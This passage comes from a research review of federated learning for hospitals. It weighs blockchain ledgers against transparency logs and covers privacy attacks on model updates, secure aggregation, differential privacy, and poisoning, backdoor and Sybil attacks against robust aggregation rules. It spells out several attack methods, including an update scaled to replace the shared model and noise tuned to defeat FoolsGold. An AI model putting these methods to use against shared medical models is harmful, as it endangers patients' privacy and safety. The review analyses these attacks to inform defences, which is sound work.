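Balla and Lalis call the method "weaker than a cryptographic proof of correct aggregation" but stronger than relying on a coordinator that discloses nothing. The method would expose the 0.35, but it might not settle the dispute that followed. The coordinator could say that the third hospital's file was unavailable at the deadline, and the ledger would have no evidence either way because the contract never fetches files.

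Balla and Lalis tested the system on handwritten digits, using a blockchain that ran on a local machine. Training with N participants over R rounds takes 2 + R(2N + 2) + N transactions, so 12 rounds take 276 transactions with 10 participants and 5,026 with 200. The larger run used 829.7 million units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, about 87% of it for reserving tickets and recording digests. Accuracy was identical to that of ordinary federated learning, as expected when both average the same updates. In separate tests with 50 participants, training still finished when up to half of the updates failed in each round, and accuracy changed by no more than a few tenths of a percentage point. These results show that the bookkeeping works, but the tests did not include a coordinator that cheats or an auditor who tries to catch it.

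Another approach is to prevent the substitution. *DIST-FL* (2026) describes a system in which several servers aggregate inside trusted hardware. This hardware consists of processors that shield a running program from the machine's owner and can attest which program is running. A ledger inside the hardware records the inputs to each aggregation and the resulting models, so that all honest servers see the same version of a round. The hospitals then depend on the hardware instead of on an auditor who repeats the work.

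### Checking updates means keeping them

A digest is useful only while somebody keeps the file it was computed from, and these files accumulate. AuditFL's largest run used a small model, yet its 2,413 model files took up 144.9 mebibytes, compared with 0.163 mebibytes for their digests. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the store behind the digests also grows with every event.

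For hospitals, the privacy risk of keeping old updates is a bigger problem than the storage they need. Updates can reveal information about the patients whose data produced them, so an archive of every hospital's updates from every round is itself sensitive. In ordinary federated learning, the aggregator can delete each update as soon as it has averaged it, but a consortium that wants to be able to recheck round 40 five years later has to keep them all.

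The same conflict arises with secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals the sum of the updates but no individual update. Tertulino and colleagues suggest adding it to TBFL to protect patients. But TBFL's aggregator has to see each update to compare it with its digest, and secure aggregation prevents that. Hospitals could instead record digests of their disguised updates. An auditor could then confirm that the disguised files were genuine, but could not examine a suspicious update without removing the disguise.

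Encrypting the archive partly helps. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every log entry its own key, so an operator can open three entries out of a thousand for an auditor and keep the rest closed. This would work for a question about one hospital's update, but to recheck an average, the auditor needs every update from that round. The individual keys also derive from a batch key, so anyone who obtains it, for instance through a court order, can open every entry in the batch.

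A time limit is another option. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which phones upload encrypted training data and a key service stops releasing the keys after a set period, though it enforces this limit only on a best-effort basis. A consortium could treat stored updates the same way, but its auditors would also lose access after the deadline.

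A sensible retention limit depends partly on legal duties to keep or delete records and partly on how long errors take to be noticed, which for a missed tumour may be years. The hospitals could also keep only the shared models and delete the individual updates. An auditor could then still confirm which model a hospital was using on a given day, but could not identify whose update had made it faulty.

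### Certificates and transparency logs

Much of this is possible without a blockchain. The case for using one depends on four premises: the system must keep out unapproved participants, it needs a tamper-evident record, the record must cover model updates, and no single party should run the system.

Conventional certificates, signed by a health ministry and checked by the aggregator, are enough to keep out unapproved participants. Tertulino and colleagues conclude that they would exclude fake hospitals as effectively as TBFL does, at negligible cost and with a delay of milliseconds. However, the aggregator's operator would enforce the rule alone and keep the only log of whom it admitted.

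A single operator can keep a tamper-evident record without consensus among many nodes. In Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, a single operator extends a Merkle tree and signs the new root after each addition. The operator can then give a short proof that the new tree contains everything in the old one, and another that a particular entry is included. According to *Right to History* (2026), Crosby and Wallach showed that 3 kilobytes are enough for such a proof in a log of 80 million events.

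*SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a review of such logs, describes what Certificate Transparency guarantees. An operator cannot show different people different versions of the log without being detected, and nobody can frame an honest operator. If the operator promised to include an entry and did not, the signed promise is evidence against it. To detect inconsistent versions, users have to compare the roots they receive, which three hospitals could do by email.

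All of these tools depend on someone doing the checking. Hicks cites a study of English local authorities, which found that accountability weakened when the government replaced formal audits with a duty to publish datasets, because publishing the data did not mean that anyone examined it. A ledger would have the same weakness if no auditor read it.

A hospital consortium could use a transparency log to record digests of model updates, since the same structure is already used for messaging keys and software packages. Tertulino and colleagues accept that transparency logs provide some auditability but object that they do not record these digests, which is true of the existing certificate logs. Yet they concede in their own comparison that a log could do this, noting that a system with certificates would need "a separate signed log" to tie updates to their senders.

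Google's system for training Android keyboard models shows that a transparency log can support federated learning on a large scale. Before a phone uploads data, it checks that the programs allowed to process the data are listed in a public log. Trusted hardware releases the decryption keys only to those programs, which outsiders can also inspect. The system, as Daly and colleagues describe it, requires no blockchain. But Google runs the whole service, and the log covers programs, not each participant's contribution, so the system does not show how hospitals that distrust one another should share control.

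A ledger does have an advantage if no single party should run the record. The operator of a transparency log cannot secretly rewrite it, but can refuse a hospital's entry or shut the service down. The other hospitals would notice, but could not add the entry themselves. With a ledger, the remaining nodes can continue if one operator does this. Tertulino and colleagues add that several aggregators can share one list of approved hospitals, so a hospital removed from the list loses access to all of them. They also say that a new aggregator can take over from one that fails, but they consider certificates simpler and cheaper if the members are willing to trust one operator.

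TBFL only partly fits this argument, because it relies on one issuer to approve hospitals and one aggregator to combine their updates. A consortium that accepts a ministry as the issuer might well let it keep the log too. Some hospitals may still want their own copy of the ministry's decisions, but a transparency log can provide that.

### Published tests for whether a blockchain is needed

*Do you need a Blockchain?* by Wüst and Gervais turns these considerations into a flowchart. Gerard (2018), in a sceptical commentary of the same title, writes it out as a list of questions. Hospitals that train a model together need to store data about the state of the process, and several of them write that data, so they answer yes to the first two questions. They do not need a blockchain if they can use a trusted third party that is always online. Otherwise, the remaining questions are whether all writers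 are known, whether all are trusted, and whether the public must be able to verify the record. The flowchart leads to a private permissioned blockchain for hospitals that know but do not fully trust one another and do not need public verification. Gerard thinks even this test is too favourable to blockchains.

For most consortia, then, the outcome depends on the third party. Bindschaedler and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing ways to protect a log. For internal audits, they recommend a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite. For parties that have agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. They consider a public blockchain justified when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary in advance. They base these recommendations on an analysis of who must trust whom and did not test the alternatives against each other.

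According to OpenGov Asia, the World Economic Forum's toolkit advises against storing private information on a blockchain, but says one may be suitable if the parties are concerned with the record of transactions and not the underlying data. Designs that store only digests follow this advice. Route Fifty's *Blockchain 101* (2018) lists questions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, including how the system will detect false data on entry. A ledger of digests cannot detect false data.

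Hospitals must trust one another's training data with or without a ledger, but a shared record can settle disagreements about who sent which update. DSHR's Blog (2018) therefore goes too far, at least for hospitals, in concluding that a blockchain is pointless if a system depends on trust anyway. That conclusion is harsher than Wüst and Gervais's own in the supply-chain discussion it draws on. The record has to be a blockchain only if the hospitals cannot name a neutral party to keep it. Hospitals in a consortium can choose one when they negotiate the agreements they need before training starts.

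## What model updates reveal about patients

An auditor who wants to recompute the average of the hospitals' updates needs every update, so the hospitals have to consider what those updates could reveal about patients. People use the word "privacy" for three separate properties. The first is that no patient file leaves the hospital's computers. The second is that nobody outside the hospital can read its individual update. The third is that nobody who has the finished model can work out whose records it was trained on.

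Federated learning alone keeps records at the hospital but doesn't ensure the other two properties. A ledger alone provides none of the three. Hospitals can keep their records on site without a ledger, and putting an update on a ledger doesn't make the update harder to read.

### Recovering a patient from one update

The simplest leak occurs in a model with a single linear layer, which multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a weight and adds a constant called the bias. With two measurements, x₁ and x₂, the output is

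z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

To train the model, the hospital computes a gradient for each parameter, which is the change in the model's error per small change in that parameter. Let d be the change in the error per small change in the output z. Raising b slightly raises z by the same amount, so the gradient for b is d. Raising w₁ slightly raises z by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is d·x₁. Dividing one by the other gives

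(gradient for w₁) / (gradient for b) = d·x₁ / d = x₁

Suppose the patient is 62 years old with a blood pressure of 140, and d is −0.3. The three gradients are −18.6, −42 and −0.3. Anyone who sees them can divide the first two by the third and get back 62 and 140, without knowing d or the diagnosis. The same is true if the hospital sends its new parameters instead, because the other participants can subtract the old ones, which they already have. After one training step, the differences are the gradients times a constant, which cancels out in the division.

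This calculation fails if the same step includes a second patient. If that patient is 40 and has a d of 0.2, the gradient for the age weight becomes −18.6 + 8 = −10.6 and the gradient for the bias becomes −0.1. The ratio is 106, which is neither patient's age. The attacker now has to find six unknowns from three numbers. With a large network, though, the attacker has millions of numbers, so recovery may still be possible even when patients are mixed together.

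### Gradient inversion on medical images

For a network with many layers, an attacker usually searches for the input instead of calculating it. In this method, called gradient inversion, the attacker starts with an arbitrary image, computes the gradient it would produce in the current model, and adjusts the image until this gradient matches the one the hospital sent. If the hospital's gradient covers a batch of 32 scans, the attacker must adjust 32 images at once to match one combined gradient, and many wrong sets of images may fit almost as well as the real scans.

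Early demonstrations recovered some images almost pixel for pixel, but recent tests on more realistic systems have been much less successful. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that turns MRI scans of the head into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy. Four centres had trained the network on data from 79 patients in total. The attacker saw the gradient from a single slice of one scan, which is easier to attack than a normal batch, and adjusted its reconstruction 30,000 times. This produced a rough outline of the head without any clinically identifiable detail. Its structural similarity to the original was about 0.16, where 1 means identical.

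Raggio and colleagues attribute the attack's failure partly to the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals according to the images being processed. They also mention that real training mixes several patients in a batch, but this cannot explain why an attack on a single slice failed. The single-slice test, which they describe as an upper bound on the risk, bounds only the risk from this attack. A better attack might recover more.

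*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) similarly concludes that, in image classification and object detection, this kind of search appears unlikely to reconstruct images from modern networks, even from one image at a time. All three object detectors in the study resisted it under normal training, but one, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable when the sites trained it in inference mode. This mode is meant for using a model, and its normalisation layers apply stored averages instead of the current batch's.

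The study assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the updates. A server that sent the hospitals a model altered to leak data could learn more. Results on images may also not carry over to tables of patient measurements. The small networks that hospitals use for such tables are closer to the linear example, and Tajabadi and colleagues note that data is easier to reconstruct from a linear model than from a deep network. Researchers in medical imaging still take the threat seriously, and *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (Jiang, Ma and Yang, 2025) presents a defence tested on several types of medical images.

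### Membership inference

An attacker may learn something sensitive about a patient without reconstructing their record. In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cancer model: a person whose record was in the training data may have cancer. The inference is strongest when everyone in the training data has the disease, and weaker when the hospitals also included healthy people for comparison.

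An ordinary model's attacker is usually an outsider who can see only its predictions, but Bai and colleagues explain that the attackers in federated learning are mainly insiders. The server and the other sites can see the model after every round, and comparing successive versions gives them more information than the final one alone.

Raggio and colleagues found this attack far more effective than gradient inversion on the same network. For each scan, the attacker computed the gradient it would produce and compared its direction with that of each centre's update. If the gradient matched one centre's update much better than the others', that centre had probably trained on the scan. Across the four centres, the attack's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. Since each centre had its own scanners, some of this success may come from recognising a centre's images rather than an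 individual patient's. The attacker also had the original MRI and CT scans, and anyone with those usually knows a lot about the patient already.

A finished model alone can reveal much less. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) tested a model trained on electronic health records by measuring the probability it assigned to the least likely items in each record. Training records scored slightly higher than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study also argues that detecting that a record was in de-identified training data is not in itself a privacy breach. It becomes much more worrying if an attacker can do so with only a few facts about a person.

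Small hospitals are probably the most exposed, because a model can more easily memorise individual records from a small training set. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) warns that these attacks put smaller healthcare organisations at greater risk.

An approved hospital can also carry out the attack. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies participants who send manipulated updates and watch how the shared model responds to particular records. Their attack got past every robust aggregation rule they examined, and their defence only partly reduced its success. In one version, the attacker can also read the honest participants' updates, which some blockchain designs allow.

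### How a ledger can expose more

When hospitals use a central aggregator, one outside party reads each update. If 20 hospitals store their updates on a ledger that they all run, each update has 19 outside readers. *Proof of Reasoning for Privacy Enhanced Federated Blockchain Learning at the Edge* (Calo and Lo, 2026) acknowledges that the transparency of a blockchain leaves the models on it open to inversion attacks.

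In Calo and Lo's design, each participant uploads its classifier's parameters to the ledger, along with at least one encoded example from its data, the classifier's answer and the correct answer, so that others can check the classifier. The encoder receives only part of the image, and Calo and Lo argue that an attacker could reconstruct at most that part. In a medical scan, though, that part might contain the tumour, and the correct answer is a patient's diagnosis.

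Entries on a ledger are permanent, so an update stored there remains available to anyone who develops a better attack ten years later. Encrypting the update first protects it only while the key stays secret and the encryption remains secure. A ledger that stores every version of the shared model also preserves the history that makes membership inference easier.

Storing only digests avoids these problems, since nobody can guess the millions of parameters behind a digest. But the details recorded with it can still reveal information. Suppose a hospital contributes to a model of a rare disease and reports 412 patients in one round and 413 in the next. Someone who knows a neighbour was admitted in between can guess the diagnosis. The times at which a hospital takes part could similarly reveal when it began treating such patients, or that its systems were down.

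Putting hashed patient numbers on the ledger is particularly risky. Although a hash function can't be reversed, an attacker can hash every possible patient number and build a table that matches each hash to its original. A computer that hashes 10 million numbers per second would get through all 10 billion ten-digit numbers in about 17 minutes. Adding a long secret random value to each number before hashing it prevents this, as long as nobody leaks the secret. The simplest solution is to keep patient identifiers off the ledger, hashed or not, which also avoids some legal questions about whether a hash counts as personal data.

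### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each update by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total. In the earlier example, the three hospitals first multiply their values (0.2, 0.4 and 0.7) by their patient counts (1,000, 3,000 and 6,000), which gives 200, 1,200 and 4,200.

Each pair of hospitals then secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One hospital in the pair adds it and the other subtracts it. Say the mask is 5,000 for the first and second hospitals, 2,000 for the first and third, and 7,000 for the second and third:

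- The first hospital sends 200 + 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,200.
- The second sends 1,200 − 5,000 + 7,000 = 3,200.
- The third sends 4,200 − 2,000 − 7,000 = −4,800.

The aggregator adds these numbers and gets 5,600, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Dividing by the 10,000 patients gives 0.56, the same weighted average as before. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked number looks completely random.

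If the third hospital loses its connection after the masks are set, the other two numbers add up to 10,400 instead of 1,400. Practical protocols therefore let the remaining participants reconstruct the missing masks. The number of pairs of hospitals also grows from 3 with three hospitals to 4,950 with a hundred, though newer protocols need fewer connections.

Raggio and colleagues tested secure aggregation with their four centres and found no measurable overhead or loss of image quality. The AUC of the membership attack fell to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54 at the four centres. They describe these values as near random, but 0.23 is well below 0.5, and an attacker who reversed every answer would score 0.77. The low value may be due to chance, since that centre had only 15 patients, but the test is worth repeating.

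The protection is also weaker in a small group. If the first two hospitals share their contributions of 200 and 1,200, they can subtract them from the total of 5,600 to get the third hospital's 4,200, and from that its value of 0.7. No masking scheme can prevent this, because the hospitals need the total to continue training. Secure aggregation also doesn't limit what the finished model reveals.

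### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the output of a computation. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one patient's record, and let M be a training method that includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Differential privacy requires that no result become much more likely because a particular patient took part. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If we ignore δ, an attacker who is initially 50% sure that a patient was in the data can become at most 73% sure when ε = 1. When ε = 3.6, the limit is 97%.

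The usual way to achieve this in training is to limit the size of each patient's gradient and then add random noise. If the limit is 1 and a patient's gradient has length 5, the hospital shrinks it to length 1, so even a very unusual patient has a limited effect. The noise is large enough to hide a contribution of that size. It does not grow with the number of patients in the batch, so it affects small batches more than large ones. Small hospitals, which most need the protection, therefore lose more accuracy. Each further training step also weakens the guarantee, and the guarantee is weaker for a patient with ten records than for a patient with one.

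Differential privacy is the only one of these methods that protects patients from someone who has the finished model. Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on the task. Raggio and colleagues did not test differential privacy because small errors in a synthetic CT scan affect the calculated radiation dose. A ledger can record the ε that a hospital declares, but it cannot show whether the hospital added the noise.

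### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute with encrypted numbers. The hospitals could encrypt 200, 1,200 and 4,200, and the aggregator could combine the encrypted values into an encryption of 5,600 without being able to read any of them. Whoever holds the decryption key then decrypts only the total.

Calo and Lo object that the method makes the matrix multiplications in neural networks very slow and cannot directly handle common steps such as setting negative values to zero. These limits seriously hinder training on encrypted data. Averaging needs only addition and multiplication by known numbers, so it avoids the worst of the slowdown, although encrypting millions of parameters still takes time and makes the messages larger.

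The hospitals also have to decide who holds the decryption key. If one hospital holds it and the encrypted updates are on a ledger, that hospital can decrypt every update ever recorded. Splitting the key so that several hospitals must cooperate to decrypt an update reduces this risk.

*Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* claims that all of these protections need more computing power than many healthcare organisations have. That seems too sweeping, because Raggio and colleagues found no measurable computational overhead from secure aggregation with four centres. The claim is more plausible for homomorphic encryption and for very large groups of centres.

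### Hiding updates while tracing harmful ones

Like a ledger that holds only digests, secure aggregation prevents anyone from inspecting individual updates. If the first hospital submits 900 instead of 0.2, the total will be implausible, but the aggregator cannot tell which hospital caused it. Defences against harmful updates generally compare updates with one another, so they cannot work on masked ones.

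Raggio and colleagues recommend secure aggregation against membership inference and the median against harmful updates. They call the two complementary but tested them separately. Using both would require a more complicated protocol, because secure aggregation gives the aggregator only the sum of the updates, from which it cannot compute their median.

One possible compromise is to add up the updates in small groups. With nine hospitals in three groups, the aggregator receives three totals and can discard one that looks wrong. Discarding a total also discards the updates from honest hospitals in that group, and each update is hidden among only three instead of nine. A consortium of three hospitals is too small to divide this way.

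Hospitals could also attach a zero-knowledge proof that their hidden update lies within agreed limits. This would rule out an update of 900, but not a harmful value within the limits. Secure hardware that the hospitals trust could compute the median without showing anyone the updates.

A third option is to keep the masked updates and unmask them only in a dispute. The first hospital sent 7,200, and its partners know the masks of 5,000 and 2,000, so together they can recover its 200 even if it refuses to cooperate. This helps an investigation, but only after the harmful update has entered the model. It also lets the partners unmask an innocent hospital. Repeating the round without the suspect is no better, because subtracting the new total from the old one reveals the suspect's update.

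None of these approaches fully resolves the conflict. Three or four hospitals may do better to let one trusted aggregator see the updates and delete them promptly, and to use differential privacy to protect patients' privacy from the other hospitals. Secure aggregation makes more sense for larger groups, where each update is hidden among many others and collusion is harder.

### Confidentiality "by design" in Swarm Learning

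Swarm Learning keeps patient records at each site and model parameters off the ledger, but each interval's leader still has access to the other sites' parameters. The method includes none of the protections above as standard, and the paper mentions differential privacy and encryption only as possible additions. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues nonetheless state that Swarm Learning "completely fulfils local confidentiality regulations by design" and allows global collaboration "with complete data confidentiality".

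The paper's 16,694 analyses, which cover the diagnosis of leukaemia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung conditions, measure how accurately the models predict disease, but not how well the models resist attempts to extract patient data. The privacy claim is therefore justified for the records but unsupported for the updates and the finished model. Tajabadi and colleagues, whose review includes Swarm Learning, likewise conclude that decentralised methods do not inherently guarantee privacy. Software design alone cannot settle whether the system complies with confidentiality regulations, which is a separate legal question.

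### What iGRAIL adds

The more recent *iGRAIL* (Das, Banerjee and Mohanty, 2026) includes some of the missing protection, combining a ledger with differential privacy, encryption and synthetic patients. Each hospital helps train a generator, a model that produces artificial records resembling real ones, and adds the artificial records to its own data before training a classifier. The hospital encrypts its update and puts a digest of the encrypted file on the ledger, along with the hospital's number, the training round and a signature. A smart contract rejects updates that are altered, repeated or from unapproved senders.

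The encryption protects updates on their way to the aggregator, which also has the key and can read each one. Only the noise, therefore, can protect patients' data from the aggregator and from anyone with the finished model. Das and colleagues tested four levels of noise on four public datasets divided among simulated hospitals. The table shows the results for the least and the most noise, with δ set to one in a million.

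| Dataset | Patients | ε, least to most noise | Accuracy, least to most noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 124.9 to 34.3 | 95.6% to 93.9% |
| Heart disease | 920 | 124.9 to 34.3 | 79.4% to 65.8% |
| Diabetes (clinical) | 100,000 | 28.7 to 3.6 | 96.5% to 96.4% |
| Diabetes (prediction) | 100,000 | 28.7 to 3.6 | 95.9% to 95.7% |

Das and colleagues highlight a 72.5% drop in ε for the cancer data, but the resulting ε of 34.3 allows a result to be about 780 trillion times as likely with a patient's record as without it. That guarantee is practically meaningless, and they acknowledge that this ε does not make leakage negligible. The guarantee is much stronger for the diabetes data, where each patient appears in a far smaller share of the training batches, but the factor is still 37. For heart disease, the extra noise led to 25 more wrong predictions among 184 test patients without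 producing a useful guarantee.

The high accuracy on the diabetes data is also misleading. Only 8.5% of these patients have diabetes, so a model can miss many of the diabetics and still be right most of the time. In the main comparison, ordinary federated learning found 90% of the diabetics in the clinical dataset, and iGRAIL found 63%. In a test group of 20,000 people with 1,700 diabetics, this means iGRAIL misses about 640 diabetics instead of 170. Its overall accuracy was higher because it raised fewer false alarms, about 100 instead of 1,600. For a screening test, most doctors would probably prefer the extra false alarms to the missed cases. iGRAIL uses both noise and synthetic patients, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them caused the change.

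It is also unclear what the noise covers. In the description of the method, it is added while training the generator, but in the description of the experiments, it is used to train the classifier. The classifier learns from real records as well as synthetic ones, so noise in the generator alone would not stop the classifier from revealing those real patients.

Das and colleagues list membership inference among the threats that iGRAIL directly addresses, but they did not test the system against membership inference or gradient inversion attacks. Their security tests checked that it accepts a valid update and rejects altered, repeated and unauthorised ones. In another test, ordinary federated learning collapsed after receiving harmful updates, while the ledger-based systems remained stable. But the files sent to the ledger-based systems failed the digest check, so the test does not show what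 would happen if an approved hospital correctly signed a harmful update. Das and colleagues accept that their checks would not catch such an update.

The experiments help separate the effect of the ledger from that of the other methods, because they include a system with a ledger but no noise or synthetic patients. On the clinical diabetes data, this system was 91.2% accurate and took 9.4 seconds for 20 rounds, the same as without a ledger. iGRAIL took 37.1 seconds, of which checking the updates took less than 0.05 seconds. Nearly all the extra time went on training the generator and adding noise inside the hospitals, neither of which requires a ledger.

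## False participants and harmful updates

A digest and a signature show which participant sent an update, but not whether the update will damage the shared model. A damaging update may come from an outsider, a dishonest member of the consortium, or an honest hospital with unusual patients. Each case requires a different response, but an aggregator that receives only numbers may be unable to distinguish them.

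An outsider can mount a Sybil attack, for instance by opening ten accounts to pose as ten hospitals. The direct remedy is to verify each applicant's identity before they join.

A credentialed insider, either a real hospital or someone who has taken over a hospital's computers, passes an identity check. It has only one identity, so the consortium can protect itself by limiting how far any single update can move the model.

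A children's hospital in a consortium of general hospitals may also send updates that differ sharply from the rest. Rejecting them would protect nobody and make the model worse for children.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Some attackers want the shared model to perform badly, and can send random numbers or train on mislabelled records. Others plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally except on inputs they have chosen. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)*, distinguish backdoors that respond to a pattern from those aimed at particular inputs. A backdoored model might miss every tumour on scans with a small white square in one corner, or miss the tumour of one particular patient. Ordinary test scans include neither the square nor that patient's scans, so the model could pass its tests.

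Averaging dilutes a single attacker's update, but the attacker can compensate by exaggerating it. Suppose ten hospitals have equal weight, the shared value of a parameter is 0.5, and the attacker wants it to be 0.8. Late in training, the other nine hospitals barely change the value, so they send about 0.5. The attacker multiplies its desired change of 0.3 by ten and sends 3.5:

(9 × 0.5 + 3.5) / 10 = 0.8

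If it does this for every parameter, it replaces the shared model with its own in one round.

*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) shows that sites that exchange models directly, without a central server, are also vulnerable to backdoor attacks, and warns that the consequences could be devastating for hospitals. It proposes limiting the size of updates as an initial defence, but leaves open how well this works against an attacker who knows about the limit.

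The harm can also spread from one site to the others. *Secure Yet Fragile* (Nussbaum, 2026) describes a study of models that connect medical images with text, in which an attack on one participant could degrade the model all participants shared. Existing defences helped but left some vulnerabilities.

### Median, trimmed mean, Krum and FoolsGold

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. If four honest hospitals send 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 for a parameter and an attacker sends 900, the unweighted average is about 180.

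The coordinate-wise median sorts the values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one, which here is 0.6. The attacker could send 900 million instead and the result would be the same.

The trimmed mean removes a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Removing one value from each end leaves 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, which average 0.57.

Krum selects one participant's entire update and discards the others. It looks for the update closest to its neighbours, using the score

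score of update i = sum of squared distances from i to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours

where n is the number of participants and f is the assumed number of attackers. The rule requires n to be greater than 2f + 2. With n = 5 and f = 1, it counts two neighbours. The hospital that sent 0.6 has the lowest score, (0.6 − 0.7)² + (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.05, so Krum uses its update. The attacker's score is about 1.6 million.

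All three rules fail when attackers are in the majority. Suppose the attacker opens more accounts and sends 900 from each. With three accounts, the median of the seven values is 0.7, which still comes from an honest hospital. With five accounts, the median of the nine values is 900.

| Rule | Four hospitals and one attacker | Four hospitals and five Sybils |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 180.4 | 500.2 |
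| Median | 0.6 | 900 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.57 | 900, after removing four values from each end |
| Krum | 0.6 | 900, because the Sybils are identical and score 0 |

FoolsGold gives little weight to participants whose past updates are too similar to someone else's. It adds up each participant's past updates and compares the directions of these sums using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Sybils that keep sending the same update therefore lose their influence even if they are in the majority.

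Another common defence, norm clipping, shrinks oversized updates to a set length, such as the median for that round. It weakens the exaggerated update in the backdoor example but has no effect on a harmful update of normal size.

### Sybil attacks on a model of hospital deaths

Tertulino and colleagues compared these rules with TBFL, their design in which the aggregator accepts updates only from hospitals with a valid credential. They used 546,028 admissions of 223,452 adult patients from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. About 2.2% of the admissions ended in death. They trained a small neural network to predict these deaths from seven variables, such as age, insurance and number of diagnoses.

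They divided the admissions among ten simulated hospitals of deliberately different sizes and death rates. In one division, the hospitals had between 8,653 and 105,576 admissions, and their death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%. They repeated the main tests with five random seeds and others with three, redividing the data each time.

Without an attack, the shared model reached a mean AUC of 0.869 after 100 rounds, compared with 0.876 for a model trained on the pooled data and an average of 0.852 for models trained at single hospitals. The experiment is a useful test of security but not of clinical value. The model uses the numbers of diagnoses and procedures, which are complete only at discharge, so it could not make these predictions during a patient's stay. In one run, it correctly flagged 1,839 of the 2,360 patients who died, but it also flagged 17,906 survivors as likely to die.

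The attack tests added 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils at round 10 of 50, so that they made up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of all participants. In the simplest attack, every Sybil sent the same random numbers and claimed to have an average number of patients. Under ordinary averaging, the AUC fell to 0.826 with two Sybils and 0.568 with five.

The robust rules worked well against five Sybils, and the median still reached 0.892. With ten, the median alone fell to 0.500 because the resulting model gave every patient the same score. Tertulino and colleagues configured the trimmed mean and Krum using the actual number of Sybils, as far as the rules allowed, but a real consortium would not know that number.

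They also tried two less obvious attacks. In one, each Sybil added its own random noise to the shared numbers so that the updates looked less alike. In the other, each Sybil trained on 5,000 real records with the labels for death and survival swapped. The second attack requires patient data like the hospitals', but its updates look normal in size. The table shows the mean AUC when half of the participants were Sybils.

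| Defence | Identical Sybils | Sybils with added noise | Sybils with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | Below 0.5 | 0.790 | 0.191 |
| Krum | Below 0.5 | 0.897 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | Failed | 0.892 |
| TBFL's identity check, then ordinary averaging | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

An AUC far below 0.5 means the model usually ranks survivors as more likely to die than patients who died. Norm clipping worked well against ten identical Sybils that sent random numbers, with an AUC of 0.880, because those numbers were much larger than honest updates. Its AUC fell to 0.202 against ten Sybils with swapped labels.

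FoolsGold failed because the added noise made the Sybils' updates less alike than those of the honest hospitals. If the noise is σ times as large as the shared numbers, the expected similarity between two Sybils is 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.99 when σ = 0.1 and 0.5 when σ = 1. The honest hospitals were learning the same task from similar patients, so their updates were more alike than that. With five Sybils and σ = 1, FoolsGold gradually took all the weight away from the honest hospitals. By round 26 the Sybils controlled the model, and its AUC ended at 0.464.

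The same noise had the opposite effect on Krum. Ten identical Sybils defeated it because they formed the tightest group, but the noise spread them apart, and Krum went back to selecting honest updates. An attacker who knows which rule the consortium uses can therefore choose the amount of noise that defeats it.

The identity check gave the same result against all these attacks because the aggregator never included a Sybil's update. The design guarantees this exclusion under the assumptions listed earlier, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works. Combined with the median, the check reached 0.893 with 5, 10 or 15 identical Sybils. The slightly lower 0.873 in the table comes from ordinary averaging, which drifted in some runs even without an attack.

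### When approved hospitals send harmful updates

The identity check does not protect against a hospital that has a valid credential. In the test by Tertulino and colleagues described earlier, the largest hospital swapped its labels, which reduced the mean AUC to 0.746 under ordinary averaging.

When the two largest hospitals swapped their labels, the mean fell to 0.411, but the three runs varied widely, ending at 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. Two insiders can therefore reverse the model's predictions or do only moderate damage, depending on how the patients are divided among the hospitals.

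Using the median after the identity check kept the AUC at 0.894 with one insider and 0.893 with two. The identity check stops an attacker from creating a majority, and the median stops a dishonest minority from controlling the result. Neither mechanism requires the ledger, because an aggregator could check ordinary certificates instead and it calculates the median outside the ledger.

The test covered only one or two insiders out of ten, and they made no attempt to hide. It did not include insiders who worked together, planted a backdoor or lied about how many patients they had. False patient counts would not affect the median, but carefully designed updates can defeat robust rules even when attackers are in the minority. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the combination as a default, not a guarantee.

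The median also has drawbacks for honest participants. It gives a hospital with 8,653 admissions as much influence as one with 105,576, and it is difficult to combine with secure aggregation, as explained earlier.

### Honest hospitals that look like attackers

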